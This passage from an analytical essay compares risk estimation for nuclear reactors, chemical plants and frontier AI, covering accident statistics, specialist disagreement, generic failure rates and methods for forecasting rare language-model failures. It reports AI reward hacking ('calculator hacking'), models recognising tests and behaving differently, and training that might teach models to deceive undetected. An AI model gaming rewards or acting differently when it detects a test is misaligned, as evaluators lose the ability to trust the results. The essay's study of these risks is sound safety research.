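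This is good evidence that plants became better at preventing ordinary accidents, but weaker evidence about meltdowns, because many expensive accidents don't involve the core. Rose and Sweeting's results also depend on which list they use. In one list, the rate of incidents and accidents fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010. In another, which covers only 16 events at level 2 or above, the rate did not clearly improve after the first 500 reactor-years.

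Forecasts of the largest accidents are very uncertain. In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. A year later, although the world's reactors had hardly changed, *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) estimated that it would take 65 to 150 years to reach the same 50% chance.

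### How much overconfidence remains

According to Wheatley and colleagues, specialists in probabilistic risk assessment respond to these comparisons by saying that the method is sound but most studies are limited in scope. Many cover only normal operation, or only accidents that start inside the plant. This reply defends the analysts better than it defends officials who quote a partial figure as the whole risk.

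The calculated rates also vary widely between plants, from one core melt in 250,000 reactor-years to one in about 2,900 in the German and American studies that Rose and Sweeting reviewed. The highest calculated rate exceeds the worldwide rate that Rose and Sweeting observed, so the method does not always produce reassuring numbers.

The American operating record is the best support for the American figures. By the end of 2011, the country's reactors had run for 3,731 reactor-years, about 3,300 of them after Three Mile Island, with no further core damage. If severe accidents happened once per 590 reactor-years, the lowest rate in Oak Ridge's precursor study, the chance of no core damage in those 3,300 reactor-years would be about 0.4%. American plants must therefore have become safer, or the precursor estimate was too high, or both.

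The same record is compatible with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the chance of at least one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years is 17%, compared with 2% for the 400 or so reactor-years before Three Mile Island. A count that stops just after an accident makes the rate look high. But the run without a core melt, now roughly 4,700 reactor-years, is too short to confirm the low figures. By the rule of three, it rules out only rates above about one in 1,600.

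The studies in the table also stopped counting soon after an accident. The World Nuclear Association's total has since passed 20,000 reactor-years, and no power reactor has suffered core damage since Fukushima. Over this longer record, Raju's six events give one accident in about 3,300 reactor-years, and the three accidents on both lists give one in 6,700. The next table shows how likely these accident totals would be if the calculated rates were correct worldwide.

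| Calculated rate per reactor-year | Chance of 3 or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 32% | 1.7% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 8% | 0.06% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.0004% |

A critic's count of six accidents is enough to reject all three rates with some confidence, while a defender's count of three leaves the first and perhaps the second plausible but makes the third hard to defend. Reactors worldwide have had core damage about three to 15 times as often as estimated in 1975 and 2008. Part of that gap comes from applying American figures to reactors that the American studies did not cover. The record of American plants since 1979 shows no overconfidence, but it is too short to rule out a tenfold error.

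Large releases of radioactivity are closer to what people mean by a catastrophe, and here the mismatch may be bigger. The highest calculated frequency that Sornette and colleagues cite for a large early release is one in 100,000 reactor-years, which implies 0.2 releases in 20,000 reactor-years. There have been two, at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which is ten times as many. If the calculated frequency were right, the chance of two or more would be just under 2%. If Chernobyl is excluded because its reactor had no full containment building, one release remains, and the chance of at least one is 18%. The evidence for a tenfold error therefore depends heavily on whether Chernobyl belongs in the comparison.

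## How well founded are the figures for chemical plants?

Many of the accident figures for chemical plants come from old handbooks, and specialist teams assessing the same plant have produced estimates that differ by factors of thousands. Chemical engineers should find it easier than nuclear engineers to collect a record that tests their figures, because chemical plants are far more numerous than reactors and share many parts, such as pumps, hoses and pressure vessels.

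### Multiplying the safeguards

An assessment often begins with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team goes through the plant's drawings section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, temperature and pressure. For a storage tank, the team takes "more temperature" and asks what could heat the contents, what would happen next and what would stop it. The study produces a list of deviations with their causes, consequences and safeguards, but no probabilities.

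Layer-of-protection analysis, a simplified event tree, assigns numbers to one deviation at a time. Suppose a tank overheats once in ten years, the operators fail to respond to the alarm one time in ten, an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, and a scrubber, which neutralises escaping gas, fails one time in ten. Multiplying these figures gives one accident in 100,000 years. Analysts usually round to powers of ten and take many of the values from standard tables, so they can work through a long list of deviations quickly.

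The safeguards reduce the accident rate by a factor of 10,000 only if they are in service and fail independently. If all three are out of service, every upset becomes an accident, and the plant has an accident every ten years. If all three are out for even 1% of the time (less than four days a year), the plant can expect an accident about once in 1,000 years, which is 100 times the calculated rate.

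A plant can lose several safeguards at once, as Union Carbide's pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, did in 1984. On the night of 2 December, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, and started a reaction that heated the contents until gas escaped over the city and killed thousands of people. A refrigeration unit should have kept the liquid cold and slowed any reaction, but managers had shut it down months earlier. The scrubber, which should have neutralized escaping gas, was on standby. The flare should have burned the gas off, but workers had removed a section of its pipe for maintenance.

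The scrubber and the flare were also too small for a release of that size, so an analyst who gave them full credit would have been wrong even if both had been running. A safeguard belongs in the calculation only if it can cope with the particular accident. Engineers from the American parent company had inspected the plant in May 1982 and warned that equipment failures or mistakes in operation and maintenance could release toxic material. Layer-of-protection analysis came into use only in the 1990s, so Bhopal did not disprove any figure calculated with it. But the accident is good evidence against assuming that safeguards fail independently, because the same managers decided how much to spend on all of them.

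### Several teams, one ammonia store

Two European exercises tested whether specialists would reach similar figures for the same installation. In the first, 11 teams assessed an ammonia plant between 1988 and 1990. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, lists the plant's main parts as a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage. Amendola, Contini and Ziomas published the results in 1992. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) report in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' final results differed very widely, but that the exercise could not analyse the causes in enough detail.

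The second exercise, ASSURANCE, ran from 1998 to 2001 and set out to find those causes. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) describe it in *Assessment of uncertainties in risk analysis of chemical establishments*. Seven teams from research institutes, a regulator, a university and a consultancy studied a real ammonia store with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank and ten smaller pressurised ones. The organisers invented the surroundings to keep the plant anonymous.

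All the teams identified the most severe accidents, though no two used exactly the same method, according to Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues in *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*. Each team also listed some accidents that others did not. To make their figures comparable, the teams agreed on 11 reference accidents, and six teams estimated how often each would happen.

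At first the teams' estimates differed by up to four orders of magnitude. For a break in one ten-inch pipe, the highest figure was 20,000 times the lowest. Much of this gap came from misunderstandings about the plant. The teams assumed pipe lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one assumed the pipe was in use for only 20 hours a year while others assumed it ran all year. When they all used the same length and running time, the gap for this pipe shrank to a factor of six.

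Agreeing on the facts about the plant helped much less elsewhere. The table gives estimates after the teams had adopted the common assumptions.

| Accident | Lowest estimate per year | Highest estimate per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in the ten-inch pipe | 1 in 1.25 million | 1 in 220,000 | 6 |
| Burst pressurised tank | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 77,000 | 33 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads ships | 1 in 77,000 | 1 in 125 | 615 |
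| Burst tank on a truck | 1 in 670 million | 1 in 210,000 | 3,100 |
| Failure of the arm that unloads trucks | 1 in 6.7 million | 1 in 480 | 14,000 |

Lauridsen and colleagues conclude that shared assumptions reduced the differences to one or two orders of magnitude in every case except the truck unloading arm. This is too generous, because four of their 11 ranges are still wider than a factor of 100. For the burst truck tank, the shared assumptions increased the disagreement. The estimates had differed by a factor of about 150, but one team then raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

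The highest figure for the truck unloading arm came from a team that had considered more ways the arm could fail. Besides a mechanical break, the team included a truck moving off by accident, a defective flange and a badly made connection. Handbooks had a failure rate only for the mechanical break, so the team guessed the other three, and these guesses made up most of the total. Lauridsen and colleagues note that without this pessimistic estimate the range would be within two orders of magnitude. But discarding it would not make the remaining figures more accurate. The team may have guessed badly, or the other teams may have left out the most common causes because no handbook listed them.

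Ordinary experience could help settle this disagreement. At ten deliveries a year, the highest estimate is one failure in about 4,800 deliveries, and the lowest is one in 67 million. About 14,000 deliveries without a failure would be enough to reject the highest estimate, by the rule of three. A company that receives 50 trucks a day would reach that number in less than ten months.

The teams agreed more closely on which accidents were more likely than on how likely they were. In their first estimates, all six rated a burst truck tank as the least probable of the reference accidents, which supports the view that such methods are more useful for comparing risks than for measuring them. After the recalculation, however, one team ranked it as the fourth most probable.

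The seventh team counted the barriers that would have to fail before an accident could happen, rather than calculating frequencies, and placed the burst truck tank among the most probable accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues object that counting barriers means little without judging their quality. Bhopal illustrates the problem, since a simple count would have included the plant's refrigeration unit, scrubber and flare.

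### How far the gas would spread

The teams also disagreed about the harm an accident would do. They calculated how far away the ammonia would still be concentrated enough to kill 1% of people exposed for half an hour. In calm weather, their answers for a ruptured ship's tank ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. One reason was that liquid ammonia spilled on water partly dissolves, and the teams' estimates of how much would evaporate instead ranged from 8% to 60%.

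Some of the differences arose because the teams defined the accident differently. One team took catastrophic rupture of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanished and released everything at once. Another assumed that the inner steel wall broke but the outer concrete wall held the liquid, and a third assumed damage to 40% of the roof. Lauridsen and colleagues give the definition of the accident their highest rating for importance, above any of the failure rates.

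When the teams combined frequencies and consequences, their results were fairly consistent on where a person who stayed in one place all year would have a one in a million chance of being killed. Five of the teams drew this line around the plant, and its average distance from the plant ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the area inside differed by a factor of about four. Estimates of the number of deaths in an accident expected once in 100,000 years varied much more, from 20 to 2,000. The organisers had deliberately made the fictional population dense, which brought out such differences.

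A single team's report would not have shown how much specialists disagree, because engineers can be sincerely confident in a range that their colleagues' estimates fall well outside. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on system reliability in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of figures between teams. The Lewis committee had made a similar complaint about the Reactor Safety Study's error bounds.

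### A failure rate and a washing machine

When a plant has no failure record of its own, analysts use a generic failure frequency, a standard rate for a type of equipment. The ASSURANCE teams took these rates from various sources, some dating to the 1970s. Teams using the same source sometimes chose different rates.

An article by the consultancy DNV, *Searching for the source of a hose leak frequency* (2015), traces one such rate to its origin. DNV's own guideline for liquefied natural gas gave ship-loading hoses four ruptures and 40 smaller leaks per million hours of use. The guideline cited a 2009 manual from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute. The manual had taken the figures from an official Dutch handbook of 1999, which took its rupture rate from a 1981 study of plants near Rotterdam and assumed that smaller leaks were ten times as frequent.

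The next source in the chain was a 1976 American study, which cited a British reliability textbook of 1972. The textbook gave four failures per million hours for lightly stressed hoses, but it cited no source and did not specify that the failures were ruptures. The American study also cited a 1971 paper on the reliability of a domestic washing machine, and that paper gave 4.12 failures per million hours for hoses and joints.

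DNV found no record of how many hoses anyone had observed or how many had failed. It concluded that the rupture rate came either from washing machines or from an unknown source in the nuclear industry, in the 1960s or earlier. Four decades of repetition had made the rate look established without adding any evidence, and a reader who found it in several handbooks could easily have taken them for independent confirmation. This one example does not show that every generic rate is equally poor.

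These rates affect where people may live. In *Evaluation of the Use of the Prescribed Quantitative Risk Assessment Method*, Uijt de Haag, Gooijer and colleagues explain that Dutch law allows no houses where a plant would expose a person to an annual risk of death above one in a million. Such a strict limit requires calculations that different consultants can reproduce, so the Netherlands decided in 2006 to prescribe the method. *The use of generic failure frequencies in QRA* (2006) reviewed the history of the Dutch failure rates to judge their credibility and proposed a way to update them. The official manual still contained the hose figures in 2009.

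Analysts agree more when they follow a common method. In *Benchmark risk analysis models*, Ale, Golbach and colleagues (2002) compared five sets of methods and software on an imaginary Dutch plant, and asked the participants to follow the government's guideline books. Every participant departed from the books somewhere, but most of the results were within a factor of ten of one another. The participants agreed most on accidents that the books covered and less where the method was less established. Ale and colleagues thought further improvement would be difficult without making the books legally binding.

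For a planner who has to treat two companies alike, this result is a great improvement on the earlier exercises. It is not evidence that the figures are correct, because five consultants who look up the same failure rate for a hose will agree even if that rate came from hoses outside the chemical industry.

### Which figures have a record behind them

For some equipment the operating record is very large. National surveys of pressure vessels in the United States, Britain and Germany cover about three million vessel-years, around 150 times the world's experience with power reactors. Several ASSURANCE teams assumed that a pressurised tank bursts once in two million years. Even if the surveys had found no bursts, they would support only an upper limit of one burst per million vessel-years. They are therefore large enough to check a figure of this size to within a small factor. No reactor fleet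 has enough operating experience for the same check on a one-in-a-million accident. But the surveys describe an average vessel, and the rate at a badly maintained plant can be much higher.

Records are also better for small failures than for large ones. In a report on natural gas piping, RIVM based its failure rate for leaking flanges, the joints between pipes, on Dutch gas industry statistics. For the piping itself, the industry's data contained no relevant leaks or ruptures. RIVM recommended improving the Dutch accident databases so that analysts could calculate failure rates from them.

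Accidents at chemical plants happen often enough to help estimate failure rates. Dutch labour inspectors investigate reportable accidents at plants that handle dangerous substances. *Deriving Major Accident Failure Frequencies with a Storybuilder Analysis of Reportable Accidents* (2012) proposed using these investigations to update failure rates, which had previously required expensive one-off studies.

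Near misses can provide evidence faster, if companies record them. The handbook rate is 44 leaks and ruptures per million hours of use. About 70,000 hours without a failure would be enough to show that this rate was too high for a particular terminal's hoses. A terminal with 20 hoses, each used for ten hours a day, reaches that total in a year. If the true rate is higher than the handbook's, it will soon be evident from the number of leaks. DNV complained that the industry could have collected much better hose data during the 40 years it spent repeating the old figure.

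Chemical engineers have good grounds for confidence about common failures that companies count, such as leaking joints, but much weaker grounds for a figure like one accident in 100,000 years. That figure also depends on a list of causes, on conventional values for how reliable the safeguards are, and on the assumption that the safeguards are independent. A Dutch planner who draws the one-in-a-million risk line around a plant can reasonably expect a consultant to draw a similar one, but nobody has observed enough plants for long enough to check whether the risk at that line is one in a million.

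## Which kinds of engineering evidence does frontier AI lack?

AI developers who want to estimate the chance of a catastrophe lack a full list of failure modes, a demonstrated limit on what a model will do, and parts whose failure rates could go into a fault tree. A chemical engineer who doubts the failure rate of a loading hose, by contrast, can collect data on hoses. AI developers can still measure how often a model misbehaves in ways they have already specified, and some of these measurements are more consistent than the figures for chemical plants.

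### Listing the failures

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed how to estimate the risks of advanced AI. They write that nuclear and aerospace engineers can specify failure modes clearly, but that nobody can do this for frontier AI because it has general-purpose abilities and works in open-ended settings. This slightly overstates what nuclear engineers can do, since their models missed 30% of the significant accident precursors at American plants between 2000 and 2010. Still, a reactor has one main task, and most of its severe accidents involve losing control of the chain reaction or failing to remove heat. Users can type any request into a general-purpose model, and the harm often depends on what someone then does with the answer.

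Neglect explains part of the gap. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most AI risk standards were written for narrow systems, that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature, and that most organisations do not systematically list possible misuses of their systems. Developers could list more misuses than they do now, although no list would be complete.

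New models also fail in new ways. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed a new form of reward hacking called calculator hacking. In reward hacking, a model scores well in training through a shortcut that its developers did not intend. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an automated search through simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before release. They work at OpenAI and ran this check in hindsight, so it is weaker evidence than if they had found an unknown behaviour in advance.

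Because the lists are incomplete, the workshop participants suggested that many current estimates of AI risk may be only lower bounds. Developers can use a lower bound to decide what to fix first, but not to show that a model is safe enough to release.

### Keeping behaviour within limits

A language model writes by repeatedly drawing the next word, or piece of a word, from a set of probabilities. Training can make a harmful continuation very improbable without ruling it out. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested this by giving 313 harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them, without trying to bypass the refusals. They first had each model answer each request once, always choosing the most probable next word. They then drew 10,000 random answers to each request.

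| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another program classified answers as harmful or harmless, and with so many answers, even rare mistakes matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even from a perfectly safe model. Olmo's low figure suggests that the program erred less often than that, so its mistakes probably do not explain the much higher figures for Llama and Qwen. Frontier models are much larger than these five and may refuse more reliably.

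Testers also cannot infer a model's behavior in one case from its behavior in another, as engineers can for a beam under different loads. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a good result for one wording is poor evidence about another. They had more success with whole sets of requests, where they could use estimates from one set to predict the average and worst results on untested requests.

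Developers also lack an upper bound on what a model can do. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests establish only a lower bound. If testers fail to get a model to write a working computer virus, the model may be incapable of it, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

### Why a trained network does not come apart

Engineers can analyse a power grid by drawing its generators, transformers and breakers, measuring how often each fails, and combining these failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this approach does not work well for modern AI, because a neural network does not divide into smaller mechanical parts.

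The difficulty comes from how developers make these networks. They start with billions of adjustable numbers, and a training program changes all of them together, a little at a time, to improve the output of the whole network. Developers don't design separate sections for tasks such as arithmetic or refusing dangerous requests, so one number can contribute to many unrelated tasks, and one task can depend on numbers spread throughout the network. A tester can check whether a pump does its job, but nobody can say what it would mean for a single number in a network to fail, so there is no obvious basic event to put at the bottom of a fault tree.

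Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside trained networks, and they have made some progress. In one result that Angell and colleagues rely on, researchers compare a model's internal activity on two sets of examples to find a pattern associated with refusing requests. They can then change the activity along that pattern to make the model refuse less often. But the pattern does not show how often a model would fail to refuse, so Angell and colleagues still had to sample its answers to find out. Wisakanto and colleagues mention interpretability only briefly, saying that researchers' best efforts have not made networks suitable for component analysis.

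The system around a network does have separate parts that engineers can test individually, such as filters and human reviewers. But if a filter is another language model trained on similar text, one disguised request may cause both the filter and the model it checks to fail. Multiplying their failure rates would then understate the risk, as with the two emergency pumps.

The steps of a cyberattack are linked in a similar way. Jackson and colleagues note that a model good at writing malicious software will probably also be good at helping it escape detection. Most current risk models treat the steps as independent. Accounting for the links becomes laborious as the number of factors grows, because five factors have ten possible pairwise links and ten factors have 45.

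### A design that keeps changing

Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation. This exaggerates the problem for many current products, whose networks stay the same between updates. But updates are frequent, while a reactor can run for decades. Williams and colleagues used data from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026.

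Experience with one release partly carries over to the next. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each kind would be as common as in the previous model worked about as well overall as their own forecasting method. However, 11 of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Even when an old record is a fair guide to common misbehaviour, it can be a poor guide to catastrophe, because a new model may be able to do something the old one could not, and the old model's clean record is no evidence about that ability.

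The people using a model change too. Misbehaviour rates often varied more over time within a single release than between releases, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions explain some of this. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) argues that language models violate the usual assumption that test data and later use come from the same distribution, and that old test samples predict future performance poorly. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that future requests need not follow the probability distribution a developer writes down for them.

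### Failures that stay hidden

Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures from hidden ones. Drivers soon notice a flat tyre, but may not discover that the spare is flat until they need it. The example comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a December 2025 article by a former ExxonMobil engineer. MIRI campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. The engineer also favours a halt, but does not claim in the article to speak for the institute.

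The engineer worries that AI training can hide failures that were evident before. Developers sometimes test whether a model will deceive them by simulating a situation where deception would benefit it. If they then train the model to pass such tests, it may become honest or get better at deceiving them undetected, and the test results look the same in both cases.

A model can also behave well only because it has recognised a test. Williams and colleagues report that models sometimes infer that they are being tested and then behave differently. They found signs of this awareness far more often in traditional safety tests than when models continued real users' conversations, where the rate was similar to that in ordinary use. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly reduced emissions when it detected an official test.

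A clean test record can be far less informative than it looks if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 1,000 conversations in real use but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one in 1,000 for the failure rate. But only 300 of the tests could have revealed the problem, so the chance of a clean result was about 74%. The correct limit from those 300 tests is one in 100. If the model recognised every test, more tests of the same kind would not help.

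Testing on real conversations largely avoids this problem for everyday misbehaviour. It is less useful for catastrophe, because ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do enormous harm. Developers have to stage such situations, and staged ones are probably easier to recognise.

### From sampled answers to rare ones

Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's method for predicting a new model's everyday misbehaviour. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed its reply, and had the new model write one instead. A third model graded the replies. After the release, they graded the new model's real conversations in the same way and compared the rates of misbehaviour. The predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was calculator hacking, which they predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 cases but found in 35.2,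 about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which better engineering might reduce.

They set out to detect any new misbehaviour that occurred in at least about one in 33,000 replies. In a service that handles a billion requests a day, misbehaviour just below that threshold could occur up to 30,000 times a day. A developer worried about rarer misbehaviour has to extrapolate.

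Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, do this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) by measuring the chance of failure for requests that have not yet caused one. For example, a model may refuse a request for instructions to make chlorine gas and still have a one in a million chance of answering it. A large deployment will include more unusual requests than a small test, so its most dangerous request will probably have a higher chance of causing a failure. The researchers use the highest chances measured in the test to predict how much higher.

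Suppose the most dangerous of 100 requests has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, when the number of requests rises tenfold. If this pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 requests would have a one in 100 (10⁻²) chance, and the most dangerous of 100,000 a one in ten (10⁻¹) chance. In practice, Jones and colleagues transform each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). They fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least as high, then extend the line to larger numbers of requests.

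Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all tests of this kind, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been much larger. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

The extrapolation assumes that requests in deployment come from the same distribution as the test requests, so an attacker who changes tactics in response to the model can invalidate it. It also assumes that the pattern among the ten worst requests continues beyond them. Anthropic's summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. But some lakes have a layer where the temperature suddenly drops, which shallow measurements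 may miss. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes the AI equivalent, in which a rare kind of task never appears in the test sample and the fitted line reflects only the common kinds. Jones and colleagues tested their method on deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation.

Other methods make failures more common to measure them. Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of a model, sample its answers, and weight each answer to correct for the change. If the unsafe version gives a particular harmful answer once in 10 tries and the original gives it once in 10,000, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

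Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a method that resembles testing a mechanical part under extra stress. In their main example, extra training had taught a small model to compare secret codes without leaking information. In 2,000 runs it typically made no mistakes, which by the rule of three shows only that its error rate is probably below one in 667. They reversed the effect of the training and kept going in that direction until mistakes were common, measured the rate there, and extrapolated back. Of 41 estimates made this way, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method can estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 from roughly 1,000 checked answers, but only for a specified mistake on a given prompt, and the tester needs full access to both the original and the trained model.

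These results go well beyond what Butler and Finelli thought feasible for software in 1993, but they have limits. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that, in small models, estimates remain fragile for the rarest events and some methods wrongly return zero. All these methods also need someone to define the failure first. They measure bad answers, and several other things usually have to go wrong before a bad answer causes a catastrophe.

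### Bands, scenarios and networks

Researchers have adapted probabilistic risk assessment to cover those further steps. In Wisakanto and colleagues' proposed framework, assessors examine an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings let it do, and the parts of society it could harm. For each of these, they ask what harm would become possible if it alone rose to its highest plausible level. They then trace how the system could cause that harm, record their assumptions, and estimate the harm's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude.

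Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". When there are no failure data, giving a band is more honest than giving an exact figure, but the true value can still lie outside the band. The specialists who assessed the same ammonia store gave initial estimates up to four orders of magnitude apart, even though they could look up failure data for pumps and pipes.

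Scenario models give more exact results. Jackson and colleagues describe an approach by Murray and colleagues that has been applied to cyberattacks. Analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often each tries, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. They take starting values from past attacks, then use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists, to estimate how much AI changes each value. Suppose 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year and 1% succeed, giving ten successful attacks. If experts think AI will double the number of attempts and triple the success rate, the model predicts 60. This sixfold increase comes entirely from the experts' estimates, although the starting figure may come from records.

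Suitable experts are scarce because they need to understand both the type of attack and how AI works in practice. Some researchers therefore use language models to simulate them. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, because the systems making the estimates are the same kind as those being assessed.

Jackson and colleagues have proposed Bayesian networks instead. These are diagrams in which each factor's probability depends on the factors leading to it, so analysts need not treat the steps of an attack as independent. Analysts can also include defences and update the result when new evidence arrives. But a factor that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs a probability for each of their 1,024 combinations, and experts have to supply most of these. A standard network also cannot represent a loop, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders do.

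The workshop paper's frank account of both approaches' weaknesses is more convincing because people who developed those approaches helped to write it. The paper describes validation as one of the least developed parts of the field. An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods, but the AI catastrophes these models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. The workshop participants did not agree on how much validation would be enough.

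Analysts can test some parts of a risk model separately. In an uplift study, researchers measure how much better novice hackers perform with access to an AI model, and analysts can compare the result with what their risk model assumed. The Reactor Safety Study similarly compared its system failure probabilities with experience, although reactor engineers had far more such data. Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several risk models and having more confidence where they agree. But models can agree simply because they rely on the same experts or the same doubtful figure, as the case of the Dutch chemical consultants shows.

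### A refinery engineer's assessment

The engineer who wrote for MIRI used to estimate risks from years or decades of historical data and detailed causal models of industrial processes. The engineer remarks that frontier AI companies have benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. In a well-run refinery, managers routinely accept at most about a one in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. The engineer plots human extinction from AI on the kind of chart used for refinery risks, using a probability from a survey of AI experts, and concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would stop work immediately.

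The engineer's professional experience supports the points about missing data and hidden failures, but not a particular probability of extinction, which the article acknowledges depends largely on arguments about how intelligent minds behave. The engineer's rough estimate that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100 also lacks supporting data.

The article also idealises older industries. American companies built large reactors in the 1950s and 1960s before anyone could give a credible accident probability, yet the engineer says that mature industries do not begin operations unless they can guarantee safety at the required level of confidence.

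A better example in the article is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. One of them, Arthur Compton, decided he would leave the project if the chance was above three in a million. No one had exploded such a bomb, so there was no operating record, but the physicists understood the reactions well enough to calculate what could happen. AI researchers do not yet have a theory that would let them do the same.

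### AI in a restricted setting

Some AI products can meet most of the conditions for a valid estimate. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort incoming letters into five folders. Ordinary software accepts only the five folder names and sends any other output to a clerk. The worst the model can do is put a letter in the wrong folder, where someone will probably notice it. The company can keep the same version of the model and test it on a random sample of its own letters. If the model makes no serious mistakes on 3,000 letters, its rate of serious mistakes is probably below one in 1,000. The network is still opaque, but this matters much less because the surrounding software limits what it can do.

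Even then, the test sample has to resemble real use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* cites research that found programs for detecting pneumonia performed unevenly across hospitals, and found evidence that they could use information specific to one hospital. The company would need to repeat its test if it opened a foreign office or installed a new version of the model. Like the makers of flight control software, it also could not show an extremely low failure rate by testing alone.

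The argument holds when the setting limits the harm, whatever the model produces. It becomes much weaker if the same product can also send emails, run programs or spend money, because the list of possible outputs is no longer short. Someone else can also connect the same model to other tools, and the letter sorter's record is no evidence about what would happen then. Many AI products can therefore be tested much like other software, but the questions about catastrophe concern general-purpose systems, which people value because they can do many different tasks.

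## What operating experience with AI exists, and what can it show?

Driverless cars have the best record of operating experience of any AI system, because their operators can count miles and crashes much as the nuclear industry counts reactor-years and accidents. That record still took years to build, even though car crashes are far more common than meltdowns.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were safe. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven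 about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

No real fleet will avoid deaths forever, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to measure the death rate. After *x* deaths, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the estimate. A margin of 20% therefore takes 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, a test needs 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

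| What the tester wants to show | Using deaths | Using reported injuries | Using reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove driverless cars safe by test driving them before selling rides. But a large improvement is much easier to detect than a small one. If driverless cars were involved in 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test of about 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that they were safer.

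*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects on Bayesian grounds that the calculation ignores the confidence that engineers already have from the precautions they took. Its author accepts that strong claims still depend heavily on that confidence.

### Waymo's miles

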